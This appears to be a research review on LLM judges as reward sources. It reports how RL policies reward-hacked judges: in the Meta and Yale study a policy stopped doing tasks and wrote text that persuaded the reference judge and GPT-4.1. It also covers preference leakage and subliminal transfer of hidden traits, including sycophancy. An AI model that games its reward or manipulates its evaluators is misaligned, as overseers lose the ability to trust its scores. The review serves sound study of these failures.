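Each judge then supplied the reward for training three policies, the Instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. Training ran for up to 1,200 updates on prompts the judges had not been trained on. It took about 120 hours, with 32 GPUs for the policy and another 32 to run a reasoning judge. At intervals, both the training judge and the reference judge scored the policy's answers to 1,000 new prompts.

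### Similar agreement, different policies

The researchers first measured how closely each judge's scores matched the reference judge's on 738 answers, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The 14B judge without reasoning scored 41.7 before fine-tuning and 87.8 after. The judges with reasoning reached 85.9 at 4B and 89.3 at 8B. Someone choosing a judge by this test would have picked the 14B judge without reasoning over the 4B judge with it.

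The two kinds of judge had very different effects when they supplied the reward. Nearly every policy ended up scoring close to the maximum of 9 from its own training judge. But when the training judge was a non-reasoning one of any size, the policy's score from the reference judge eventually fell. With larger judges, the score peaked higher and fell later. The researchers also tried four strengths of KL penalty with the 14B judge, and none prevented the decline.

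The reference judge's scores kept rising for policies trained with the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 updates and then much faster. Policies trained with the 1.7B reasoning judge reached a higher peak than those trained with the non-reasoning 1.7B judge, but their scores also declined afterward.

A test on a fixed set of answers can easily miss the judge errors that matter in RL. Suppose a judge greatly overrates a kind of answer that makes up one in 10,000 of the policy's outputs. A test of 738 answers has about a 7% chance of containing one. Over 1,200 updates of at least 1,024 answers each, the policy would produce more than 100 of them. Each would receive a higher reward than the other answers in its group, so training would make them more common.

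This is why the kind of error matters more than the error rate, according to Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards. If errors are random, they weaken the training signal by a factor of:

*J* = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected)

One LLM judge in their review accepted 33.6% of wrong maths answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, so its *J* is 0.50. Random errors of that size would roughly halve learning speed. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions (*J* = 0.2), and the policy still reached 72.0% on a maths benchmark, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. In another, a checker wrongly rewarded any answer containing a certain keyword. The policy learned to use the keyword and ended at 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker.

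Other studies also found that the more accurate judge isn't always the better source of reward. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a more accurate probe trained a worse policy. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b judged less accurately when it gave ratings from 0 to 10 than when it answered true or false. Yet training on the ratings produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons, probably because the ratings had fewer ties. The differences were small. The larger gpt-oss-120b graded the policies, so the judge and the grader may also share some preferences.

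### What the traces contributed

To find out why the reasoning judges did better, the Meta and Yale researchers changed one part of the recipe at a time. The last column shows how the reference judge rated the policies.

| Judge | Trace length (tokens) | Agreement | Policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, scores only | – | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, scores only, with rubrics from the reference judge | – | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
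| 8B reasoning, trained by RL alone | Not reported | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 8B reasoning, distilled at low effort | 43 | 79.9 | Reward hacking |
| 8B reasoning, distilled at medium effort | 200 | 86.0 | Better, but below high effort |
| 8B reasoning, distilled at high effort | 982 | 89.3 | Scores kept rising |

Agreement doesn't explain these outcomes. The judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table, but the policies trained with it still hacked the reward. The 8B judge trained by RL alone had the same agreement as the medium-effort judge but led to worse policies. At 4B, leaving out the distilled traces lowered agreement by less than a point (from 85.9 to 85.1), and reward hacking returned.

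Reasoning alone doesn't explain the successful judges' results either. The judges trained only by RL also reasoned before scoring, and an untuned Qwen3-4B with reasoning enabled produced only limited improvement. The successful judges had learned from the reference judge's long reasoning traces. The comparison of effort levels is less controlled than the others because the low-effort judge had about 125,000 training examples, while the other two had about 165,000.

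The same contrast appeared when judges compared two answers instead of scoring one. The fine-tuned 8B judge that reasoned agreed with the reference judge on 94.8% of pairs, compared with 90.0% for the one that did not. The researchers used each judge to train Llama, rewarding every answer by how often it beat the others in its group. Only the policy trained with the reasoning judge continued to do well with the reference judge. Comparing every answer with every other made training about six times slower.

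### What the high-scoring policies had learned

The researchers read more than 100 outputs from the Llama policy trained by the 4B reasoning judge and found that the policy had stopped doing the tasks. It was instead writing text that persuaded judges to approve its responses, which weakens the strong case that the earlier results seemed to make for distilling long traces.

The reference judge already had instructions to mark down answers written to win a high score. The researchers added warnings about this particular behaviour and changed the prompt format, but the reference judge still gave high scores.

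The outputs also worked on a judge that had played no part in training. On Arena-Hard-V2, a newer version of Arena-Hard with a creative writing section, GPT-4.1 compared the policies' answers with those of a baseline model. These are the scores after the benchmark's correction for style:

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained by the pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8 | 86.2 |
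| Llama 3.1 8B, trained by the 4B reasoning judge | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2 | 48.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6 | 60.6 |

An 8B model scored higher on creative writing than both DeepSeek-R1 and the model that did the grading. Without the style correction, the policy trained by the pairwise judge won more than 97% of comparisons in both sections. The two Qwen policies didn't reach this level on Arena-Hard, which the researchers attribute to the policies' different starting models.

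This changes what the earlier comparison means. Policies trained with non-reasoning judges learned to produce outputs that the training judge scored too highly but the reference judge did not, so the hacking was easy to see. With reasoning judges, both the training judge and the reference judge scored the policies' outputs too highly. As Gupta and Joshi put it, reasoning judges "moved the hacking to the gold judge". Gains on Arena-Hard, such as the one from STEP-GRM's preference pairs, therefore need a check that doesn't rely on an LLM judge.

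### Why the teacher can't certify the result

A distilled judge shares some errors with its teacher and makes others of its own. Distillation can remove only the student's own errors, because the training labels come from the teacher. If the teacher gives a bad answer 9 out of 10, the student's loss falls when it learns to do the same. As the student copies its teacher more closely, shared errors make up a larger proportion of those that remain. A policy that exploits the student's errors will then tend to exploit shared ones, which raise the teacher's score too.

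Results from the judges trained by RL alone support this interpretation. Those judges had learned from the teacher's scores but not from its traces, and the teacher detected when policies exploited them. Training on long traces seems to have made the student similar enough to the teacher that the same outputs could exploit both.

These outputs also fooled GPT-4.1, which was not the teacher, so the weakness may be common to many LLM judges rather than specific to the teacher. If so, a careful reasoning judge blocks the simpler ways of earning reward and leaves the policy with only the outputs that fool most strong models. Distilling the same student from an unrelated teacher would help separate the two explanations. If a policy trained with that judge still fooled gpt-oss-120b, the weakness would be general.

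Under either explanation, a high score from the teacher is poor evidence that the policy has improved. Adding another LLM judge may not help much, since a judge from a different project made the same mistake.

### Checking against known answers

When a task has a known answer, nobody needs a second judge to tell whether the policy improved. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small Qwen2.5 policies on school maths problems. The reward came from ready-made judges that saw the solution but not the correct answer, and replied yes or no without reasoning. The table shows the 0.5B policy on 200 new problems, before training and after 150 updates:

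| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Policies fooled better judges less, but no judge produced a clear gain in accuracy. Across 12 combinations of judge and policy, the judge's initial ability to separate right from wrong answers correlated at −0.69 with how thoroughly the policy eventually fooled it (95% confidence interval −0.94 to −0.14). Wang also trained both policies with rewards based on the correct answers. This raised the 1.5B policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, whereas training with the 7B judge had left it unchanged. The 0.5B policy made no clear gain even with correct rewards, so the judge may not be the cause of the flat result in the last row.

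The answers that fooled these judges looked ordinary. In one, the policy worked through a problem correctly until the last line, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. A person skimming the outputs would probably miss that error.

Giving the judge the correct answer removes much of this opportunity. In trivia experiments with small policies, *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found that RL taught 0.28 wrong answers per training question with judges that had no reference answer, 0.05 with a judge that had one, and 0.01 with a plain answer key. FARE also had a reference to compare against on the problems where it succeeded as a verifier.

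### Checking open-ended answers

For open-ended tasks, an evaluation can at least use judges unrelated to the one supplying the reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions using rubrics from RubricHub. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward in some runs and gpt-oss-120b in others. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics, but only for evaluation.

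At each checkpoint, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated the share, weighted by importance, that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. Often, a criterion asked for two things and the judge credited it when the response did only one.

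The same problem appeared on HealthBench, which uses different rubrics. The medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge peaked at 200 updates and had lost a quarter of its gain by 450, but GPT-4o-mini's own scores did not show this decline. The policy trained with gpt-oss-120b was still improving when training ended.

Removing the rubrics from the evaluation exposed a separate fault. The panel of three judges preferred the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b to the original model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the medical rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on including something, so the policy wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of the claims were wrong. A more accurate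 judge can't fix this, because it would only follow the same incomplete rubric more closely.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared how probable the policy found those answers with and without the rubric. The gap between the two probabilities narrowed as the policy learned to follow the rubric. Within each run, this measure had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score, and the two peaked within 100 updates of each other. The measure can show when a policy has stopped learning to follow the rubric, but not whether the rubric has the right criteria.

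Panels of LLM judges are less independent than they look. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated how many independent judges would be worth as much as a panel of *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ:

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

Nine judges whose errors correlate at φ = 0.391 are equivalent to *n* = 2.18 independent judges. At the same correlation, three judges are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and no panel, however large, would reach 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Correlations may be even higher on outputs that a policy has learned to write because they fool judges.

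Repairing the judge helps, but only against known weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which fine-tuning a judge on short texts that had fooled it prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge. A new search then found other texts that made the repaired judges accept between 9% and 31% of wrong answers.

### What people would add

Human readers found the problem in the Meta and Yale study. The reference judge did not detect it, even with revised prompts, and neither did GPT-4.1 on Arena-Hard. Reading a sample takes little time compared with 120 hours of training. If a policy uses a trick in 5% of its outputs, 59 random outputs give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and if the policy uses it constantly, the first few outputs would show it. The sample should come from several checkpoints, since the reference judge's scores rose sharply only after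 700 updates or more.

Reading for obvious tricks would not have caught the arithmetic errors in Wang's experiment or all the extra false claims in the medical answers. Catching them requires people to check the facts, ideally by comparing answers from before and after training without knowing which is which. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel with medical and science experts, and found that it applied individual criteria about as consistently as people do. But neither they nor the Meta and Yale researchers had human raters compare the trained policies with the original models, so the size of any real improvement is unknown.

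## What biases does training on model-written evaluations pass on?

Fine-tuning on model-written evaluations passes on biases more directly than RL does. A student trained to reproduce a teacher's verdicts also learns the teacher's mistaken preferences, whereas an RL policy finds a judge's weak points by trial and error.

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues described three biases in LLM judges: towards answers in a certain position, towards longer answers, and towards the judge's own text. A student model can learn each bias from wrong labels, when the bias changes the verdict, or from reasoning traces that give a biased reason for a correct verdict. Filtering out traces with wrong verdicts doesn't catch the second kind.

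The direction and strength of a bias depend on the teacher. Most judges in the 2023 study favoured the first answer. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 picked whichever summary came second in 794 pairs and whichever came first in one. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second summary (273 against 27), as did DeepSeek-V4-Flash, though less strongly (68 against 38).

### What the counter-measures achieve

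Researchers who create preference data with an LLM often counter position bias by having it judge each pair in both orders and counting a disagreement as a tie, according to the survey by Li and colleagues. Another remedy needs only one judgment per pair and adds copies with the order swapped to the training data. This made JudgeLM's verdicts more consistent. Park and colleagues found no significant gain in consistency for their judge, though its accuracy rose on every benchmark.

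Park and colleagues also trained on debiased pairs, in which the wrong answer has a tempting feature. This raised an 8B judge's score on EvalBiasBench from 66.3 to 85.0, whereas richer traces produced only small gains on the related EvalBias test. The team designed the training pairs and EvalBiasBench around the same biases, so the gain may be smaller for biases they didn't anticipate.

Learning to write rationales can help too, as it did for Con-J when its labels were biased towards longer answers.

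A judge's preference for its own text is harder to measure, because its own answers may be better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes studies that separate bias from quality by using tasks with checkable answers, and others that found judges favour models that are from the same family or behave similarly to them. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) notes that few researchers had tried to reduce the bias.

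### Preference leakage

A judge may also favour a model that learned from its text. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied three ways in which the model that writes the training data can be related to the judge:

- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, through fine-tuning or through training on its outputs.
- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

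For the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on each set of answers. They used base models because instruction-tuned ones might already have been trained on another LLM's text. The same three LLMs then compared the fine-tuned models' answers to the prompts from Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

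Let WR(*i*, *j*) be the win rate of the student trained on model *i*'s text when model *j* is the judge. The preference leakage score for models *i* and *j* is:

PLS(*i*, *j*) = ½ [(WR(*i*, *i*) − AVG(*i*, *j*)) / AVG(*i*, *j*) + (WR(*j*, *j*) − AVG(*j*, *i*)) / AVG(*j*, *i*)]

AVG(*i*, *j*) = [WR(*i*, *i*) + WR(*i*, *j*)] / 2

Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's student 60% of the time when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini judges. Each student's average win rate is 50%, each term is 10/50, and the score is 20%. For evenly matched students, the score equals the gap between a student's win rates under the two judges.

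| Models compared | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that leakage is widespread, but every large score in the table involves Gemini. The score shows that two judges disagree in favour of their own students, but it can't identify which judge is biased. If there are no ties, both terms have the same numerator, so one biased judge is enough to produce a high score. GPT-4o and Llama may also have similar preferences, in which case each could favour the other's student as much as its own.

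The researchers then used the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini to compare kinds of relatedness:

| Relationship between data writer and judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
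| Same family, different series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

In the inheritance tests, a Mistral model trained on the judge's text wrote the training data for a second Mistral model. The second model was never trained on the judge's own text, yet the leakage was almost as strong. A developer who buys or downloads a dataset may therefore have a leakage problem without knowing which model's style the data carries.

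Leakage rose with the proportion of one model's text in the training data, and no proportion was low enough to be safe. Mixing in human-written answers or text from other models therefore reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it. Leakage was greatest in the smallest student models, possibly because they learn surface features more readily than content. It was lowest on maths questions and higher in subjective areas such as writing.

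### Why leakage is hard to detect

Asking a judge to recognise its own student's answers doesn't reveal the problem. The three judges were right 30% to 53% of the time, no better than guessing. A small trained classifier, however, could tell which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, so the students' answers do contain a recognisable style.

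Rewriting the answers to remove that style cut the leakage from 17.5% to 9.0% between GPT-4o and Gemini, but only from 18.8% to 14.6% between Llama and Gemini.

Researchers tested ways to reduce GPT-4's bias toward its student's answers, using human-labelled pairs in which one answer came from a student of GPT-4. They measured the difference between the rate at which GPT-4 wrongly chose its student's answer and the rate at which it wrongly rejected it. The difference was 17.8 points at first, 18.3 with a modified prompt, 18.7 after paraphrasing and 15.6 with step-by-step reasoning. Calibrating the judge on a separate set of examples cut it to 7.3. Paraphrasing did not help here, although removing style had helped in the other experiment, so rewriting is not a dependable fix.

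### When one family picks the answers and grades the result

Leakage can inflate the measured benefit of response selection. In *Crowd Comparative Reasoning*, for example, GPT-4o could pick its own answers, and a related model usually grades AlpacaEval 2.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose GPT-4o picked its own answer half the time, rather than the quarter expected from random choice among the four models. Training entirely on GPT-4o's text gave a leakage score of 7.6% on AlpacaEval 2 with a judge from the same series. If leakage is proportional to the share of text, the extra quarter would add about 2 points between evenly matched students, and a little less at the win rates near 20% in that experiment. This could explain all of Qwen's 1.3-point gain over random choice, but only part of Llama's 7.1-point gain.

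A better baseline would pick answers at random, but take the same number from each source model as the judge did. The comparison would show whether the judge picked good answers or just favoured one source model. The grader should also come from a different model family from the models that generated or selected the data.

Leakage is weaker when the judge only labels the student's own answers. Li and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o and Gemini each choose between two answers from a student, then training the student on the choices with DPO. The average leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for SFT on text GPT-4o and Gemini wrote. A judge that picks from one model's attempts, as in GraphForge, also has fewer stylistic differences to choose between.

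### Models that make the same mistakes

Choosing a grader from another family helps less if both families make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this on multiple-choice questions. Their measure, CAPA, compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance:

κ = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp)

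The observed agreement, *c*_obs, is the probability that the two models pick the same option, averaged over the questions. The chance agreement, *c*_exp, is the agreement expected by chance if each model keeps its accuracy but spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options. Two models that are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions would agree on 65.3% by chance (0.8² + 0.2²/3). If they actually agree on 80%, κ is 0.42. A κ of 0 means their errors are independent.

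Nine judges then marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without seeing the correct answers. They gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, which can happen when a judge makes the same mistake as the model it is marking and so accepts the wrong answer. Qwen2.5-72B marked Qwen2.5-7B right 71% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B only 67%, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). After the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy, similarity and marks still correlated at 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge.

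Training on another model's labels also helped less when the two models were similar. Goel and colleagues trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from models with 1 to 3 billion, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. On average, the larger models' accuracy rose by 7.4 points from 75.1%, overtaking that of the smaller models. The gain was smaller when the two models' mistakes were more similar (*r* = −0.85), but controlling for differences in accuracy reduced this correlation to −0.35.

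A comparison of 130 models found that more capable models had more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. The evidence is correlational and dates from early 2025. If the trend has continued, replacing a GPT judge with an equally strong Claude or Gemini judge provides a less independent check than one might expect from another company's model.

### Hidden traits in unrelated data

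All of these biases concern the quality of answers, so a developer can at least look for them. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that models can also pass on traits through data that seems unrelated to those traits, which they called subliminal learning. In the set-up described in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), researchers tell a teacher model in its prompt that it loves owls, then have it continue lists of numbers. A program discards any output that contains anything but numbers. A student model from the same base model learns to reproduce the remaining lists, and often begins to name the owl as its favourite animal.

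Reasoning traces can carry such traits too. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found that animal preferences passed through eight new kinds of data, including step-by-step answers to common-sense questions. The effect was uneven. With news summaries, a preference for whales transferred almost every time, but a preference for giraffes never did.

Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA. It also depended on the prompt. One student model named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers when given the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without it, not far above the 8.9% before training.

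Feng and colleagues dispute the first finding. They tuned the learning rate separately for each setting and found that the effect grew stronger as they restricted training more tightly. With 25,800 number lists from a teacher that favored cats, a student with the smallest possible LoRA update named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with full fine-tuning. Penalizing large weight changes and adding more data also strengthened the effect. Full fine-tuning could also pass on the trait, but it needed far more examples. Small LoRA updates and large datasets are common in judge training, so developers can't assume that cautious training settings will block hidden traits.

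### Can selection alone plant a trait?

In response selection, the judge writes nothing that the student sees. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, showed that choosing examples can be enough. They took an existing preference dataset and scored each pair by how much a system prompt *s*, such as an instruction to answer in Spanish, shifted a model towards the preferred answer *r*⁺ over the rejected one *r*⁻:

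*w* = [log π(*r*⁺|*p*, *s*) − log π(*r*⁻|*p*, *s*)] − [log π(*r*⁺|*p*) − log π(*r*⁻|*p*)]

Here *p* is the user's prompt. A student trained on the highest-scoring pairs answered in Spanish, although the dataset contained no Spanish. Each pair is only slightly correlated with the trait, but thousands of small correlations in the same direction add up. The method worked even when the student and the scoring model had different architectures. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used the method to pick 25,000 of 740,000 pairs, and the resulting students were more sycophantic or more misaligned than students trained on a random subset.

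These researchers deliberately selected for a trait, which an ordinary judge does not do. *Near-Duplicate Image Selection Transfers Preferences in Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested selection without that intent. A model trained to prefer owls chose among eight nearly identical versions of each of 8,000 photographs, picking the one that made the photograph's fixed caption most probable. The prompt did not mention owls. With Qwen3-VL, a student trained on these choices named the owl in 39.1% of answers, compared with 28.6% for a student trained on a neutral model's choices. In three other models, the difference was only 0.5 to 1.3 points.

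### What this shows about judges

Two studies tested judges directly. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral student wrote five number lists for each prompt. A judge from the same base model, prompted to love a certain animal, chose the best and worst lists. DPO on these choices moved the student's preference for cats by 13.3 points, for lions by 13.2 and for pandas by 1.4, compared with a student trained on the same labels reversed.

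However, the researchers scored each list by how much the animal prompt raised its probability, which isolates the hidden preference. When they asked the judge which list it preferred, which is how a judge normally chooses, the student trained on its choices often moved in the wrong direction. That student favoured the judge's animal more than the reversed student did on 0% of questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. Fine-tuning the judge to love the animal gave results from 0% to 84%.

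*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested whether a judge can pass a preference to a student model through rewards. Students with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters wrote invented words or numbers, and the reward was based on the probability the judge assigned to each text. In 17 of 46 usable combinations of student, judge and animals, the student's preference shifted towards the judge's preferred animal, with a false-discovery rate of 5%. Removing only the difference between two judges' rewards eliminated the effect in both combinations tested.

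The shifts were small. In the median case, the odds of one animal against another changed by about 6%, and the animals that students named in their own answers changed in only two combinations. Kim and Choi detected no transfer with judges from another family or with larger judges. Another test used judges that preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers. By the end of training, the student had moved towards the judge's preference in four of 12 combinations and away from it in two.

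These studies show that a judge can pass on a hidden preference to a small model built from the same base, mostly when the training signal comes from the judge's token probabilities. They don't show that a judge reliably passes on a hidden preference when it writes a trace and a verdict about real answers, or that a distilled judge inherits its teacher's hidden traits. The results for reasoning traces make it worth testing whether distilled judges inherit these traits, especially when the teacher and student share a base model.

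### Repeated rounds

Biases can build up when a model trains on its own judgments more than once. Yuan and colleagues at Meta introduced self-rewarding training in 2024. In this method, a model writes several answers to each prompt, judges them itself, trains on the resulting preference pairs with DPO, and repeats the process. Better judging can lead to better answers, but no one outside the loop corrects the judge's mistakes.

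The evidence on whether hidden preferences grow over rounds is mixed. Magistrali and colleagues say they can strengthen. In a second round, the effect grew for all three animals with SFT (from 2.3 to 3.7 points for lions, for example) but shrank for all three with DPO.

Repeated training can also cause model collapse, in which a model gets worse as it learns from its own output. A verifier that rejects bad examples can prevent this, but the model then moves towards the verifier's beliefs, as Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, proved for a simple case. Their model is a linear regression, *y* = *x*ᵀθ\* + noise, where θ\* is the true set of parameters. The proof assumes that:

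- the verifier's beliefs centre on a fixed point θ_c, and the truth lies within a distance *r* of it;
- the verifier accepts an example only if *y* is close enough to *x*ᵀθ_c;
- each round trains only on accepted examples that the latest model generated, with inputs spread evenly over a fixed set of independent directions.

After *k* rounds, the model's parameters θₖ then satisfy:

E‖θₖ − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ^(2*k*) E‖θ₀ − θ_c‖² + *d*σ² Σⱼ ρ^(2(*k*−*j*)−1) / *n*ⱼ

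Here *d* is the number of parameters, σ² the variance of the noise, *n*ⱼ the number of accepted examples per direction in round *j*, and ρ a constant between 0 and 1. The sum runs over rounds 0 to *k* − 1. The first term shrinks every round. If the number of accepted examples keeps growing, the second term goes to zero, so the model converges to θ_c wherever it began. A stricter verifier makes the model converge faster, but to the same point.

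Suppose a model has one parameter, whose true value is 10, and the verifier's centre is 11. A model that starts at 8 improves until it reaches 10, then gets worse and settles at 11, so its error falls from 2 to 1 overall. A model that starts at 9.5 also settles at 11, but its error doubles from 0.5 to 1. The same verifier can therefore help a weak model and harm a good one, and in both cases the best version comes partway through training.

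Yi and colleagues saw similar patterns in experiments. An image generator that began with 500 real handwritten digits improved over 40 rounds with a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, and almost matched a generator trained on all 60,000. It stopped improving early or got worse with weaker verifiers, and got much worse without one. A small language model that summarised news also improved and then levelled off, but its verifier compared each summary with a human-written one.

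In both experiments, the verifier had information that the model lacked. The proof also assumes that the verifier stays fixed, so it doesn't cover self-rewarding training, where the judge changes with the model. That judge may drift, as one did in the image-generation experiment that retrained a judge on its own labels. A team that trains over several rounds should test the version from each round against human or checkable labels from outside the loop and keep the best one, which may not be the last.
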